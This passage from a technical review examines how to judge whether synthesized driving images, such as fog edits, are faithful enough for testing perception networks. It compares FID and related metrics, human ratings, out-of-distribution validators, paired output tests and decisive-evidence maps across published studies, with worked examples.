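| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all three distances, so the version that lost nearly every comparison had the better FID and KID scores. Inconsistent ratings can't explain this, because the raters' kappa was 0.99.

The experiment covers only two versions of one generator, and the raters chose the image that looked better, which isn't quite the same as choosing the more realistic one. The ratings and the distances were also based on different images. The raters saw images for a set of test prompts that includes art and illustrations, while the distances came from a comparison with 30,000 COCO photographs. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because CMMD used the same COCO photographs and its result matched the raters' preference.

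### Faces over a wide range of quality

Neither experiment established how large a difference in FID has to be before people notice it. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) studied this with one face-generating GAN, saved at 24 points during training as its FID fell from 20.84 to 4.68. They took 30 faces from each point and added 720 real photographs. Twenty participants saw each image for 350 milliseconds and judged it real or fake.

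Here FID broadly agreed with human judgments. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for FID was −0.32, so each additional point multiplied the odds of a "real" answer by e^(−0.32), or 0.73. For a participant who judges half of the faces real at an FID of 4.68, the model predicts 45% at 5.25, 20% at 8.97 and fewer than 1% at 20.84.

A gap of ten FID points was thus obvious to people, but a gap of half a point was small compared with the differences among participants. In the model, the standard deviation among participants was about 1 on the log-odds scale, equivalent to three points of FID. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure read much like kappa, was only 0.30. Participants also took longer to call a face fake when its FID was low, which suggests a hesitation not captured by their yes-or-no answers.

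The design used by Nierula and colleagues may make FID look somewhat better than it is. They kept only the training points at which FID had improved, which leaves out any period when the faces got better and FID got worse. They also entered the real photographs, which were half of the data, in the model with an FID of zero, so part of the slope reflects the difference between photographs and GAN images.

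Nierula and colleagues then looked at faces whose FID did not match the participants' judgments. Badly generated glasses made a face look fake even when its FID was low, and well-generated glasses made a face look real even when its FID was high. Skin texture and the area around the eyes also caused mismatches. They attribute this to Inception features, which give too little weight to small details that people notice.

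That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from inspecting selected images. Each face is also assigned the FID of its training point. Faces in any set vary in quality, so individual faces would differ from the set's score even if that score were perfect.

The study narrows the earlier criticism of FID. FID followed human judgment when one generator improved at one kind of picture, but not when Stein and colleagues compared different kinds of generators or when Jayasumana and colleagues compared two versions of a generator on varied subjects. This fits the contrast that Lee and Pak found between face and COCO reference sets. If FID works on driving photographs more as it does on faces, it may be good enough to track large improvements in one fog generator.

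*Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a small study in which researchers recreated one real image at three levels of realism. FID improved from the lowest level to the highest. However, the researchers assigned the levels themselves and computed FID from only six patches per image, far too few for a reliable estimate.

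### What happens with driving scenes

According to the survey *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), FID, KID and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) are still the standard measures of realism, while human comparisons are the reference for rare scenes. FVD applies the Fréchet formula to features of whole clips instead of single frames.

*MAD* (Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores and human ratings for two ways of adapting LTX, a general video generator, to driving. One is ordinary fine-tuning on driving footage. The other, the paper's own MAD-LTX, first generates moving skeletons of cars and people and then turns them into realistic video. Researchers who specialize in computer vision for driving watched pairs of anonymized videos that began with the same frame. The preferences below are for the video they found better overall, or harder to distinguish from real footage.

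| Generator size | Method | FID | FVD | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.66 | 67.17 | 16 |
| 2 billion parameters | MAD-LTX | 3.72 | 92.79 | 29 |
| 13 billion parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.94 | 69.56 | 15 |
| 13 billion parameters | MAD-LTX | 2.39 | 59.61 | 33 |

FID was better for ordinary fine-tuning at both generator sizes, but the raters preferred MAD-LTX at both. FVD was better for MAD-LTX only at the larger size. If the preferences are counts of independent answers, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the smaller generator's 29 to 16 about 7% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the larger generator's 33 to 15 about 1% of the time. The disagreement between FID and the raters is therefore fairly convincing for the larger generator and less so for the smaller one.

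One cause is that FID treats each frame separately, so it doesn't penalize a car that stops for no reason. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the raters also preferred MAD-LTX on visual quality alone. Rahimi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning made the generated trajectories less varied, and they suspect it led the generator to memorize training videos. Frames that closely resemble the training videos could have a low FID even in an implausible video, though the study didn't test this. *DriveCtrl* (2026) argues more broadly that neither FID nor FVD measures whether a scene makes sense.

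In WorldLens, automatic scores agree more closely with human ratings, at least for whole videos. Liang and colleagues measured FVD for the same six driving-scene generators that their annotators rated. Ranking the generators by FVD gives almost the same order as ranking them by mean overall realism, with only two swaps between neighbors (a rank correlation of 0.89). DiST-4D was best on both measures (an FVD of 58.08 and a mean rating of 2.32) and MagicDrive was worst on both (222.00 and 2.06). But the mean ratings span only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, so the order of the four generators in between is not very reliable.

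The automatic scores for individual objects agreed less well with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of only 0.37 for both pedestrians and vehicles. The pedestrian score was a classifier's confidence that a cropped figure looked real. People gave DiST-4D's pedestrians the highest mean rating, but the classifier gave them the second-lowest score, 51%. DreamForge's pedestrians scored highest among the generated ones, at 77%, and real pedestrians scored 97%. A likely reason for the disagreement is that the classifier used still crops, while the annotators also saw how the pedestrians moved. But the human ratings for pedestrians were so close together that the disagreement may be partly noise.

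*CoLT-Drive* (2026) includes ratings of edited driving images, which are closer to a tester's fog images than generated video is. Five raters judged 250 edited images and 75 real photographs of unusual situations without knowing which were which. For 91.2% of the edited images, the median rating was at least 4 out of 5 for both realism and physical plausibility. Agreement on realism, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78, much higher than the 0.30 for briefly shown faces. An automatic score cannot consistently match raters who disagree with one another, so ratings like these would test FID or a validator more fairly than the face ratings do.

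### Validators compared with 220 people

For single images, the main evidence comes from Riccio and Tonella, who compared the validators DAIV and SelfOracle with human assessors. They used five test generators:

- DeepXplore changes the lighting or adds small patches.
- DLFuzz adds slight noise.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a generative model.
- DeepJanus redraws digits from vector outlines.

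Each tool produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, all starting from a 5. All but DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet images, starting from a pizza. Each image went to two of the 220 assessors, who either chose what it showed or said that it didn't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity, which left 914 of 1,080.

On average, the validators' decisions matched the assessors' 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the images. A rule that accepted every image without looking at it would have matched them 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. Adding up the counts for all the tools and datasets shows why the validators did no better:

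| Validator's decision | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV accepted | 603 | 55 |
| DAIV rejected | 216 | 40 |
| SelfOracle accepted | 712 | 66 |
| SelfOracle rejected | 107 | 29 |

DAIV rejected 26% of the images that people accepted and 42% of those that people rejected. For SelfOracle, the figures were 13% and 31%. These overall percentages are approximate because the paper's acceptance rates and counts for DLFuzz's digits don't quite match. All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were house numbers from DeepJanus. SelfOracle accepted all 65 of the images from every other source that people rejected.

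DeepJanus also accounts for many of the wrong rejections. Its house numbers are black-and-white outlines, while the validators learned from color photographs. DAIV rejected all 100 images, and SelfOracle rejected 99. The assessors agreed with each other on 76 of the images and accepted 46 of those (61%) because they could still read a number. They rejected the only image that SelfOracle accepted.

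The results for DeepXplore's handwritten digits were even worse. People accepted 75 and rejected 18. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 good digits and DAIV rejected 65, while both accepted all 18 bad ones. Riccio and Tonella attribute the wrong rejections to the background, which was no longer completely black. The bad digits may have passed because a patch can make a digit unreadable while leaving most of the background black, though this is a guess.

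The validators made the opposite error on Sinvad's ImageNet images. Both validators accepted all 20, while people agreed on ten of the images and accepted only six of those (60%). The validators did accept images that people rejected, but the rate is very uncertain with so few images, and the 95% interval for human acceptance runs from about 26% to 88%.

### When everyone accepts an image with the wrong label

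Both validators accepted all 100 of the house-number images that Sinvad generated. Human raters agreed with each other on 74 of them and accepted 67 of those (90%), so the scores and the raters largely agreed about validity. But only about six of those 67 images (9%) still showed a 5, the digit they were labeled with.

This happens because Sinvad compresses an image into a short list of numbers, changes one of them at random, and decodes the result. The decoder was trained to produce house numbers, so a changed list can easily become a convincing picture of another digit. The validators check only whether the image resembles their training data, which contain every digit.

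How often images kept their label depended on the tool and the task. Among valid handwritten digits, 99% of DLFuzz's images kept their label, compared with 58% of Sinvad's and 54% of those from Feature Perturbations. For house numbers, the average over the five tools was 38%. But all 20 ImageNet images from Feature Perturbations still showed a pizza, so altering a generative model's internal values doesn't always change the content. A weather generator regenerates the whole frame, as Sinvad does, and it might leave a large truck recognizable but turn a distant pedestrian into a signpost.

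### Five defects in a driving image

The studies above do not test all three kinds of evidence on the same defects in weather-edited street photographs, so the table combines their results with reasoning from the earlier sections and marks the inferred entries. Each entry is for a set in which most images share the defect.

| Image | FID | Out-of-distribution score | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight shift in color or brightness everywhere | Worse, although the shift may be harmless (inferred) | Rejection is likely if the training images are uniform, as with DeepXplore's digits; less likely for varied street photographs (inferred) | Accepts it if the scene is clear (inferred) |
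| Distant pedestrian missing | Hardly changes and may improve (inferred) | Accepts it (inferred) | Accepts the scene as realistic unless the task is to find pedestrians (inferred) |
| Fog equally thick at every distance | Slightly worse at most (inferred) | Accepts it, because smooth haze is easy to reconstruct (inferred) | Gives a lower rating if there is time to look (inferred) |
| Generator noise too faint to see | Depends on the resizing and the feature network (inferred) | Varies: DAIV rejected 59 of 99 digits with DLFuzz's slight noise, and SelfOracle rejected none | Accepts it, as people did all 99 of those digits |
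| Real photograph of rare weather | Worse if the reference set lacks such weather (inferred) | Often rejects it, as DeepRoad's check did with real rain | Usually accepts it (inferred from Stein and colleagues' result on rare images) |

A missing pedestrian is the most dangerous case for a tester, because the image can still pass all three checks. The tester could detect the omission by comparing the pedestrians that raters mark with the source image's labels.

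## Testing whether the network gives the same output on real and synthesized images

The network under test may respond differently to a synthesized fog image than to a real photograph of the same foggy street, even if raters find the synthesized image realistic and every pedestrian is still in it. Running the network on both images and comparing the outputs tests this directly.

### Four levels of fidelity

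*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four levels of fidelity for a single synthesized image. Each level compares the image with the set of all real images that fit a scene description, such as a foggy street with a pedestrian at the curb. A synthesized image s is faithful at a given level if at least one real image r in this set meets that level's condition below. In the conditions, f is the network under test, fₗ is the output of its layer l, D is a distance, and ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses separately for each level.

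| Fidelity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Input value | D(s, r) ≤ ε |
| Latent feature | D(fₗ(s), fₗ(r)) ≤ ε for every layer l that the tester has chosen |
| Output value | D(f(s), f(r)) ≤ ε |
| Safety-aware | f(s) and f(r) agree on everything that matters for safety |

Input-value fidelity depends only on pixels, but the other three kinds of fidelity depend on the network, so an image can be faithful for one detector and not for another. An image with high latent-feature fidelity can still have low output fidelity, because the remaining layers can amplify a small difference in features.

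Safety-aware fidelity is less strict than output fidelity. Suppose a slow-moving car has one pedestrian at the curb 30 meters ahead and another 200 meters away. If the detector finds the distant pedestrian only in the real image, the outputs differ, but safety-aware fidelity still holds because the difference poses no danger yet. It also holds if the detector misses the near pedestrian in both images, in which case the synthesized image has revealed a real fault.

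The words "at least one" make all four definitions lenient. If a detector misses the near pedestrian in one of every hundred real images that fit the description, a synthesized image on which it misses her counts as faithful, because a real image with the same result exists. A generator whose images all cause a miss would therefore still pass. In practice the tester has only a few real images, and a closer one may exist, so the measured distance is an upper bound on the true distance. This makes the measurement conservative.

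To test safety-aware fidelity, Cheng and colleagues took 90 photographs from KITTI, a widely used collection of German driving images, and made three synthesized versions of each. They counted the large objects that a detector found in only one image of a pair. They then adjusted the synthesized images using 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness. For the detector FCOS and images restyled to look like the simulator CARLA, the count ranged from 105 to 123. FCOS did best with contrast and brightness raised by 20%, whereas another detector, SSD300, did best with contrast lowered by 20% and brightness lowered by 10%.

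No single setting was best for both detectors, but the experiment used the same 90 photographs to choose the settings and to score them. Cheng and colleagues also treated objects with small boxes as too distant to matter, which they concede is an oversimplification. A size limit that suits cars could exclude a pedestrian thirty meters away.

### Why photorealism is not enough

A network is locally robust around an image if pixel changes smaller than some radius cannot change the output by more than a set tolerance. Cheng and colleagues prove that if a synthesized image is within this radius of a real image of the scene, it has output fidelity as well as input fidelity.

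The proof starts from input fidelity, which means that some real image lies within the radius of the synthesized one. The network's output on that real image must therefore be within the tolerance of its output on the synthesized image, as output fidelity requires.

Suppose a steering network's angle changes by at most 1° as long as no pixel changes by more than 2 levels out of 255. If a synthesized image is within 1.5 levels of a real photograph at every pixel, the network's angles for the two images differ by at most 1°. If some pixels are off by 6 levels, a person might see no difference, but this bound no longer applies, and the angles could be identical or 20° apart.

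A photorealistic image can fall outside the robustness radius, because the radius depends on the network rather than on what people can see. Adversarial examples show that the radius is tiny for many networks, since changes too faint for people to see can alter the output completely. Even two consecutive photographs from a parked car may differ by more than 2 levels in at least one pixel because of sensor noise. The lemma will therefore rarely cover a synthesized fog image, so the tester has to measure the outputs.

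### Running a paired test

Virtual KITTI provides ready-made pairs of real and synthesized images by recreating some KITTI drives with computer graphics, following the original camera path frame by frame. According to *C-DFF* (2026), which compares how networks process such pairs, good pairing is essential because misalignment inflates the measured distances. The tester should also keep the network's weights fixed and resize and compress both images in the same way.

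The output distance depends on the task. For steering, it can be the difference between the two angles in degrees. The tester should keep the sign, because a constant pull to the left can take a car off the road, while random errors of the same size partly cancel. For segmentation, the tester can compare the two outputs by computing the intersection over union (IoU) for each class, which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The share of matching pixels would be a poor choice, because a distant pedestrian who occupies 0.1% of the frame could vanish from one output while 99.9% of the pixels still match.

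For detection, the tester matches boxes by their overlap. Suppose a detector finds three objects in a real fog photograph and three in its synthesized twin:

| Object | Real image | Synthesized image | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | 100 × 60 pixels | Same size, 3 pixels right and 2 down | 0.88 |
| Pedestrian | 17 × 57 pixels | Same size, 3 pixels right and 2 down | 0.66 |
| Distant car | Found | Missed | 0 |
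| Signpost taken for a person | Not reported | Reported | 0 |

The pedestrian's two boxes share 14 × 55 = 770 pixels and together cover 2 × 969 − 770 = 1,168, so their IoU is 0.66. The near car's boxes are just as far apart but have a higher IoU because they are larger.

One measure of agreement is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of boxes in the two images. If a match requires an IoU of 0.5, the car and the pedestrian both match, and agreement is 2 × 2/6 = 0.67. If a match requires 0.7, only the car matches and agreement falls to 0.33, although the detector found the pedestrian in both images. The tester should therefore use a lower threshold for small objects or report results at several thresholds.

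Overall agreement can also conceal the errors that matter most in a test. Imagine 100 pedestrians who are visible in both images of their pairs:

| | Found in synthesized image | Missed in synthesized image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in real image | 80 | 7 |
| Missed in real image | 5 | 8 |

The outputs agree for 88 of the 100 pedestrians. But the tester would report 15 misses from the synthesized images, and only eight of them (53%) also happen in the real images. The tester would also overlook five of the 13 real misses (38%). These two rates are more useful to the tester than the 88% agreement rate.

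### How much do two real images disagree?

A detector may report a pedestrian at a confidence of 0.51 but not at 0.49, so small differences between two real photographs of the same scene can change its output. The tester needs to know how often this happens. Suppose the detector gives the same result for 94 of 100 pedestrians on two real images of each scene, and for 88 on a real image and a synthesized one. The synthesized images are then six percentage points below the achievable agreement of 94%, rather than twelve points below 100%.

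Consecutive frames from a parked car are the easiest source of real pairs, but they differ by little more than sensor noise. Frames from a moving car also differ in viewpoint. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the car travels 1.4 meters between frames, which makes a pedestrian thirty meters away appear about 5% larger. A second drive along the same road adds changes in light and traffic. The baseline should include the kinds of differences that also exist between the real and synthesized images, and no others.

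Published comparisons often lack such a baseline. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) used neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which learn a scene from photographs and can render it from new viewpoints. They held back some photographs, rendered the same views, and ran three detectors on both versions. To measure agreement, they scored the detections on rendered images, treating those on real images as correct, then swapped the roles and averaged the two scores.

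On a scale where 100 is perfect, agreement between outputs on real and rendered images was 46.3 for the detector FCOS3D, 55.4 for PETR and 76.6 for BEVFormer. The rendered images were the same each time, so the large differences come from the detectors. Real images score 100 only because each is compared with itself, so it is unclear how much of BEVFormer's 23.4-point shortfall would also appear between two real photographs.

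High agreement between outputs does not show that the network relied on the same parts of both images. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested ten generators in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* and found that agreement in outputs was at most weakly related to agreement in the evidence the network used to produce them.

### SSIM and LPIPS

Several metrics compare the two images of a pair without running the network under test. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results. For windows x and y it is

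SSIM = (2μxμy + c₁)(2σxy + c₂) / ((μx² + μy² + c₁)(σx² + σy² + c₂)),

where μ is a window's mean pixel value, σ² its variance, σxy the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

SSIM is useful for fog only if the tester compares the synthesized image with a real foggy one, because even perfect fog would score below the maximum of 1 against its clear source image. If fog halves the contrast in a window and leaves its mean unchanged, the covariance between the clear and foggy windows is half the clear window's variance, and the foggy window's variance is a quarter of it. Ignoring the constants, SSIM is then 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

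Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a pretrained network and compares their features at each position in several layers. It weights the squared differences, averages them over positions, and sums the results across layers. A lower score means the images are more similar. Its developers chose the weights to match people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS needs well-aligned pairs because it compares features position by position, whereas FID compares whole sets of images.

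### Do image metrics predict the network's errors?

Lambertenghi and Stocco tested how well 13 existing metrics predict network behavior. They used simulator images translated to look real, with no change of weather. For vehicle detection, they ran the detector YOLOv3 on 1,064 pairs of real and simulated images from KITTI and Virtual KITTI. For lane keeping, they ran the steering network DAVE-2 on 197 pairs from a one-sixteenth-scale car on an indoor track and its simulator. They aligned the lane-keeping pairs by hand.

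For each task, they trained pix2pix for about 23 hours and CycleGAN for about two and a half hours. They saved each model at roughly 10%, 50% and 90% of training, which gave them six translated versions of the simulator images. They ran the network on these and the real images, and measured its error against the correct labels, its confidence, and the image regions it relied on.

In detection, only the most fully trained CycleGAN produced images on which the network's error did not differ significantly from its error on real images. In lane keeping, the difference was not significant for two CycleGAN versions and one pix2pix version. A nonsignificant difference doesn't establish that the errors are the same, though Lambertenghi and Stocco treat it as if it does. Even if the average errors matched, YOLOv3 could have missed different cars in the real and synthesized images, which comparing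 its outputs directly would reveal.

The table shows how some of the metrics correlated with prediction error. The first three each score a whole set of images, so each has one correlation per task. The others score single images and have a separate correlation for each of the six translated sets.

| Metric | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| FID | 0.24 | 0.64 |
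| KID | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.03 |
| Segmentation score, all classes | −0.09 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Segmentation score, relevant class only | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

Each of FID's correlations rests on only six translated sets, too few to show that FID works better for lane keeping than for detection, or that it works for either. With six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. FID's correlation is 0.64 for lane keeping (p = 0.17, 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.96) and 0.24 for detection (95% interval from −0.71 to 0.88).

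Lambertenghi and Stocco report the Inception Score's correlation of 0.41 as significant, but with six image sets its p-value is 0.42. If they also counted the untranslated simulator images as a seventh set, the correlation would still need to reach 0.75 to be significant. Across both tasks and all three measures of behavior, only two of the 18 set-level correlations exceed 0.81, the threshold for six sets, and chance alone would produce about one. The six sets also aren't independent, because each model contributed three stages of the same training.

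The single-image metrics have the opposite problem. A correlation of just 0.06 would be significant with 1,064 independent pairs, as would one of 0.14 with 197. But most of the correlations are weak, and some have the wrong sign. A higher SSIM means the images are more alike, so errors should be smaller. They were in lane keeping, but in detection a higher SSIM was associated with larger errors for all three pix2pix versions.

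The segmentation score limited to the relevant class was steadier. To compute it, Lambertenghi and Stocco fine-tuned a segmentation network on each task and compared its output on the translated image with the correct segmentation of the original. They counted only vehicles for detection and only the road for lane keeping. The score's correlations with prediction error all had the right sign, ranging from 0.15 to 0.57. A score from the same network did worse when they counted all classes, so ignoring irrelevant parts of the scene accounted for much of the benefit.

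A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in error, and 0.15 for about 2%. The score would also be hard to use for synthesized fog. A segmentation network may miss a car because the generator erased it, because the fog looks wrong, or because real fog would hide it too. A tester who discarded every image with a bad score would also discard the difficult but realistic ones.

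Lindström and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about FID. For BEVFormer, both FID and LPIPS correlated clearly with detection agreement across driving sequences. When they rendered the scene from one meter to the side, FID rose from 52.0 to 77.0 and BEVFormer's agreement fell from 77.4 to 68.3. At two meters, FID was 95.7 and agreement was 59.5. However, they had no real photographs from the shifted positions, and they point out that a detector might respond differently there even to real images.

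The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Lindström and colleagues followed one rendering method as its images got better or worse, whereas Lambertenghi and Stocco compared two kinds of translator. FID also matched human judgments better as a single face generator improved than across different generators. A tester might therefore use FID to track one fog generator, after checking on pairs of real and synthesized images that FID follows the outputs of the network under test.

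### Fewer failures after translation

In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini and Nejati (2024) tested four steering networks and the detector YOLOv5 on simulator images before and after translation. They compared CycleGAN, neural style transfer (which applies the texture of one image to another), and their own translator, SAEVAE. SAEVAE learns to preserve the simulator image's content while producing an image that a variational autoencoder trained on the target images can easily reconstruct.

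The average steering error was 0.245 on the target images and 0.522 on the simulator images. SAEVAE reduced the simulator error to 0.364, which closes 57% of the gap. CycleGAN reduced it to 0.469, and style transfer left it at 0.522. The target images for steering came from the Udacity Jungle dataset, not a real camera. Amini and Nejati chose this dataset because its images resemble real ones. The result shows that translation can reduce the difference between two image collections, but not that it brings a network's behavior closer to its behavior on real roads.

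The detection experiment did use real KITTI photographs. YOLOv5's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0143 on the real photographs, 0.0065 on the simulator images, 0.0079 on simulator images translated with SAEVAE and 0.0038 on those translated with CycleGAN. A detector that scores 0.0143 on real photographs barely works, so we can't learn much from these differences about how translation would affect a competent one.

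Amini and Nejati also had the steering networks drive in a simulator. When SAEVAE translated the simulator's images, the network called Autumn left its lane an average of 1.59 times per scenario, down from 2.10. They count this as an improvement because the networks were unfamiliar with the simulator's images. The drop is an improvement only if the failures that disappeared were false, because translation could also hide a real fault, for example by sharpening a lane marking that a real camera would record as faint. To test whether translated images still reveal faults, they counted clusters in each network's features, but they did not confirm any of the faults with real images.

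### Comparing with physical runs

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) had real outcomes for comparison. They drove a small physical car around indoor tracks with obstacles. They repeated the runs in full simulation, with the physical car moving but receiving simulated sensor data, and in mixed reality, where the car received real sensor data with simulated objects added. They tested a camera-based steering network and a modular system that detects obstacles with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor.

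| System and course | Physical failures | Full simulation | Physical car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the camera system, the simulation produced failures on a course that the physical car completed every time, and none in the room where the physical car always failed. The failures on the course persisted when the physical car used simulated images, so they probably came from the images and not from the simulated motion of the car.

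The lidar results show why a comparison needs repeated real runs. The physical car failed in four of eight runs on the same course. If the true failure rate is one half, a single physical run and a single run of a perfect simulation would have different outcomes half the time. Even with eight runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate extends from 16% to 84%, so the same count in mixed reality doesn't prove that the two failure rates are equal.

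Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the camera images. In the obstacle scenes, SSIM with the real images was 0.21 for simulation and 0.93 for mixed reality, which agrees with the driving results. This agreement supports SSIM less than it seems to, because most of a mixed-reality image is a real photograph. A fog edit changes nearly every pixel, so the good results for mixed reality may not hold for fog edits.

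### Photographing the same place in both conditions

All these comparisons had a real counterpart, but a fog edit usually has none, so the tester has to settle for partial substitutes.

One test is to add fog to a clear ACDC photograph, run the network on the result, and compare the output with that for a real foggy photograph of the same place. This works best for fixed objects such as the road, lane markings and traffic signs. Some disagreement is inevitable because the cars and pedestrians will be different and the camera position will differ slightly. Comparing the network's outputs for two real foggy photographs of the same place would show how much disagreement these differences cause.

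The fog must also be equally thick in both images. The tester can estimate its thickness from how visible a building at a known distance is, but should not adjust the synthesized fog to make the network's outputs agree, because the comparison would then be circular.

For a closer match, the tester could leave a camera in one spot and photograph a parked car and a mannequin before and after fog arrives. This would give pairs of images that differ almost only in the fog, but only for one scene. Neither approach would show that the network responds correctly to synthesized fog around a moving pedestrian on another street.

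### Comparing matched groups

With enough real foggy images, the tester can compare failure rates instead of individual outputs. The real and synthesized images should have similar pedestrian sizes, fog thickness and road types. Suppose the detector misses 60 of 200 pedestrians in real fog and 64 of 200 in synthesized fog. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 11. The tester would need many more pedestrians to rule out a difference of five points.

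Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison when they used the image generator DALL-E 3 to recreate KITTI scenes from written descriptions. They could not control the number and position of the cars well enough to compare images one by one, so they compared how often the detectors missed nearby objects.

Matched groups can also show whether synthesized weather ranks different networks correctly. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested many segmentation networks on real ACDC images and on clear street photographs altered with simple filters. Across networks, the correlation between scores on synthetic and real images was 0.867 for snow but 0.349 for fog. Scores in real fog correlated more strongly, at 0.680, with scores on synthetic frost, which the filter produces by laying a semitransparent picture of frost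 over the photograph. The synthetic snow looked unlike real snow to people, so a filter can rank networks well even if its images look unrealistic.

Scores on real and synthetic images can be highly correlated and still differ. If three networks score 70, 60 and 50 on real fog and 50, 40 and 30 on synthetic fog, the correlation is perfect, but each synthetic score is 20 points too low. Some of the correlation may also arise because better networks score higher on any images. The tester should therefore check whether synthetic fog scores predict real fog scores better than clear-weather scores do.

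Even if a network fails equally often on real and synthesized images, it may fail for different reasons. In real fog, a detector might miss pedestrians in dark clothing, while in synthesized fog it might miss pedestrians near a generator artifact. The tester could then estimate how often the detector fails in fog, but could not be confident that a failure on a synthesized image would also occur in the corresponding real scene.

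### Using the generator without an edit

The tester can also pass a clear photograph through the generator without requesting a change in weather. The original photograph is then the matching real image, with the same pedestrians and viewpoint. Any difference between the network's outputs on the two images must come from the generator's processing, unless the network's output varies even on identical input.

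The NeRF experiment is a close parallel because its rendered views were meant to reproduce existing photographs. Agreement ranged from 46.3 to 76.6, even though the scenes were unchanged. If agreement were that low for a fog generator adding no fog, the tester would have little reason to blame the network for failures on the generator's foggy images.

One test is to have the generator reproduce a real image without changing it, then check whether the network gives the same output on both. How much this reveals depends on the generator. An editor that copies the pixels when told to change nothing would pass easily, even if it introduces artifacts when it adds fog. With a diffusion model that compresses and decodes every image, the test at least reveals errors from those steps. With CycleGAN, the tester can give the clear-to-fog generator a real foggy photograph, which it should leave nearly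 unchanged. Turning a clear photograph foggy and back again would be less useful, because the second generator can restore details from traces hidden in the foggy image.

Testing a network on images that the generator has processed without an edit can't establish whether the generator's fog is realistic. It also gives only a rough idea of how many failures the generator causes. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 pedestrians in clear photographs, misses 20 of them after the generator processes the images without an edit, and misses 150 after it adds fog. Artifacts may be responsible for more than 20 of the 150 misses, because fog lowers the contrast around each pedestrian, and an artifact that made no difference in clear weather may then be enough to make the detector miss one.

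## Testing whether the network relies on the same evidence

A steering network may output the same angle for a photograph and its synthesized counterpart while relying on different parts of the two images. It might use the lane lines in the photograph but use a streak that the generator left in the sky of the synthesized image. Comparing the angles would not reveal this. If a tester then fades the lane lines in the synthesized image to see whether the car still keeps its lane, the angle stays correct because the streak is still there. The network passes a test that it might fail on a real road with faded lines.

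*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a comparable shortcut in a driving planner that works from a list of nearby objects instead of an image. The planner correctly steers around a construction site in its own lane, but it also swerved when the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane. When they removed the cones behind the construction sign, it did not react. Testing only the original scene would not have revealed these failures.

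### Finding a small change that moves the output

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, which they first posted in December 2025, introduced Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF) to find such cases. It compares the decisive evidence in the two images of a pair, meaning the parts whose change would change the network's output. In a November 2026 follow-up, Safaei and colleagues compute it as follows:

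1. Run the network on the real image x and reduce its output to one number, s(x). For a steering network this is the steering value. For a network that marks drivable road, it is the average probability of "drivable" over all pixels.
2. Set a target t that differs from s(x) by 0.1.
3. Adjust the pixels step by step to get an altered image x′ that makes this sum small: (s(x′) − t)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′).
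4. Among the altered images whose output moved by at least 80% of the intended 0.1, keep the one with the smallest average pixel change.
5. Record how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three color channels. This is the evidence map.
6. Divide the map into a 16-by-16 grid and average it within each cell.
7. Do the same for the synthesized image and take the mean squared difference between the two grids.

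In step 3, the first term pulls the output toward the target and the second penalizes large changes. The third term discourages speckled changes by using the total variation (TV), which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. The weights w and λ set the balance among the three terms. The search finds a small change, though not necessarily the smallest one.

If aᵢ and bᵢ are the values in cell i for the real and synthesized images, then

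DFF = (1/256) · Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)².

Despite the word "fidelity", DFF is a distance, so lower is better. A grid of only four cells is enough to see how it behaves:

| Cell | Real image | Synthesized: evidence moves to the sky | Synthesized: same places, larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, left | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Sky, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, left | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Road, right | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
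| DFF | – | 0.0032 | 0.0020 |

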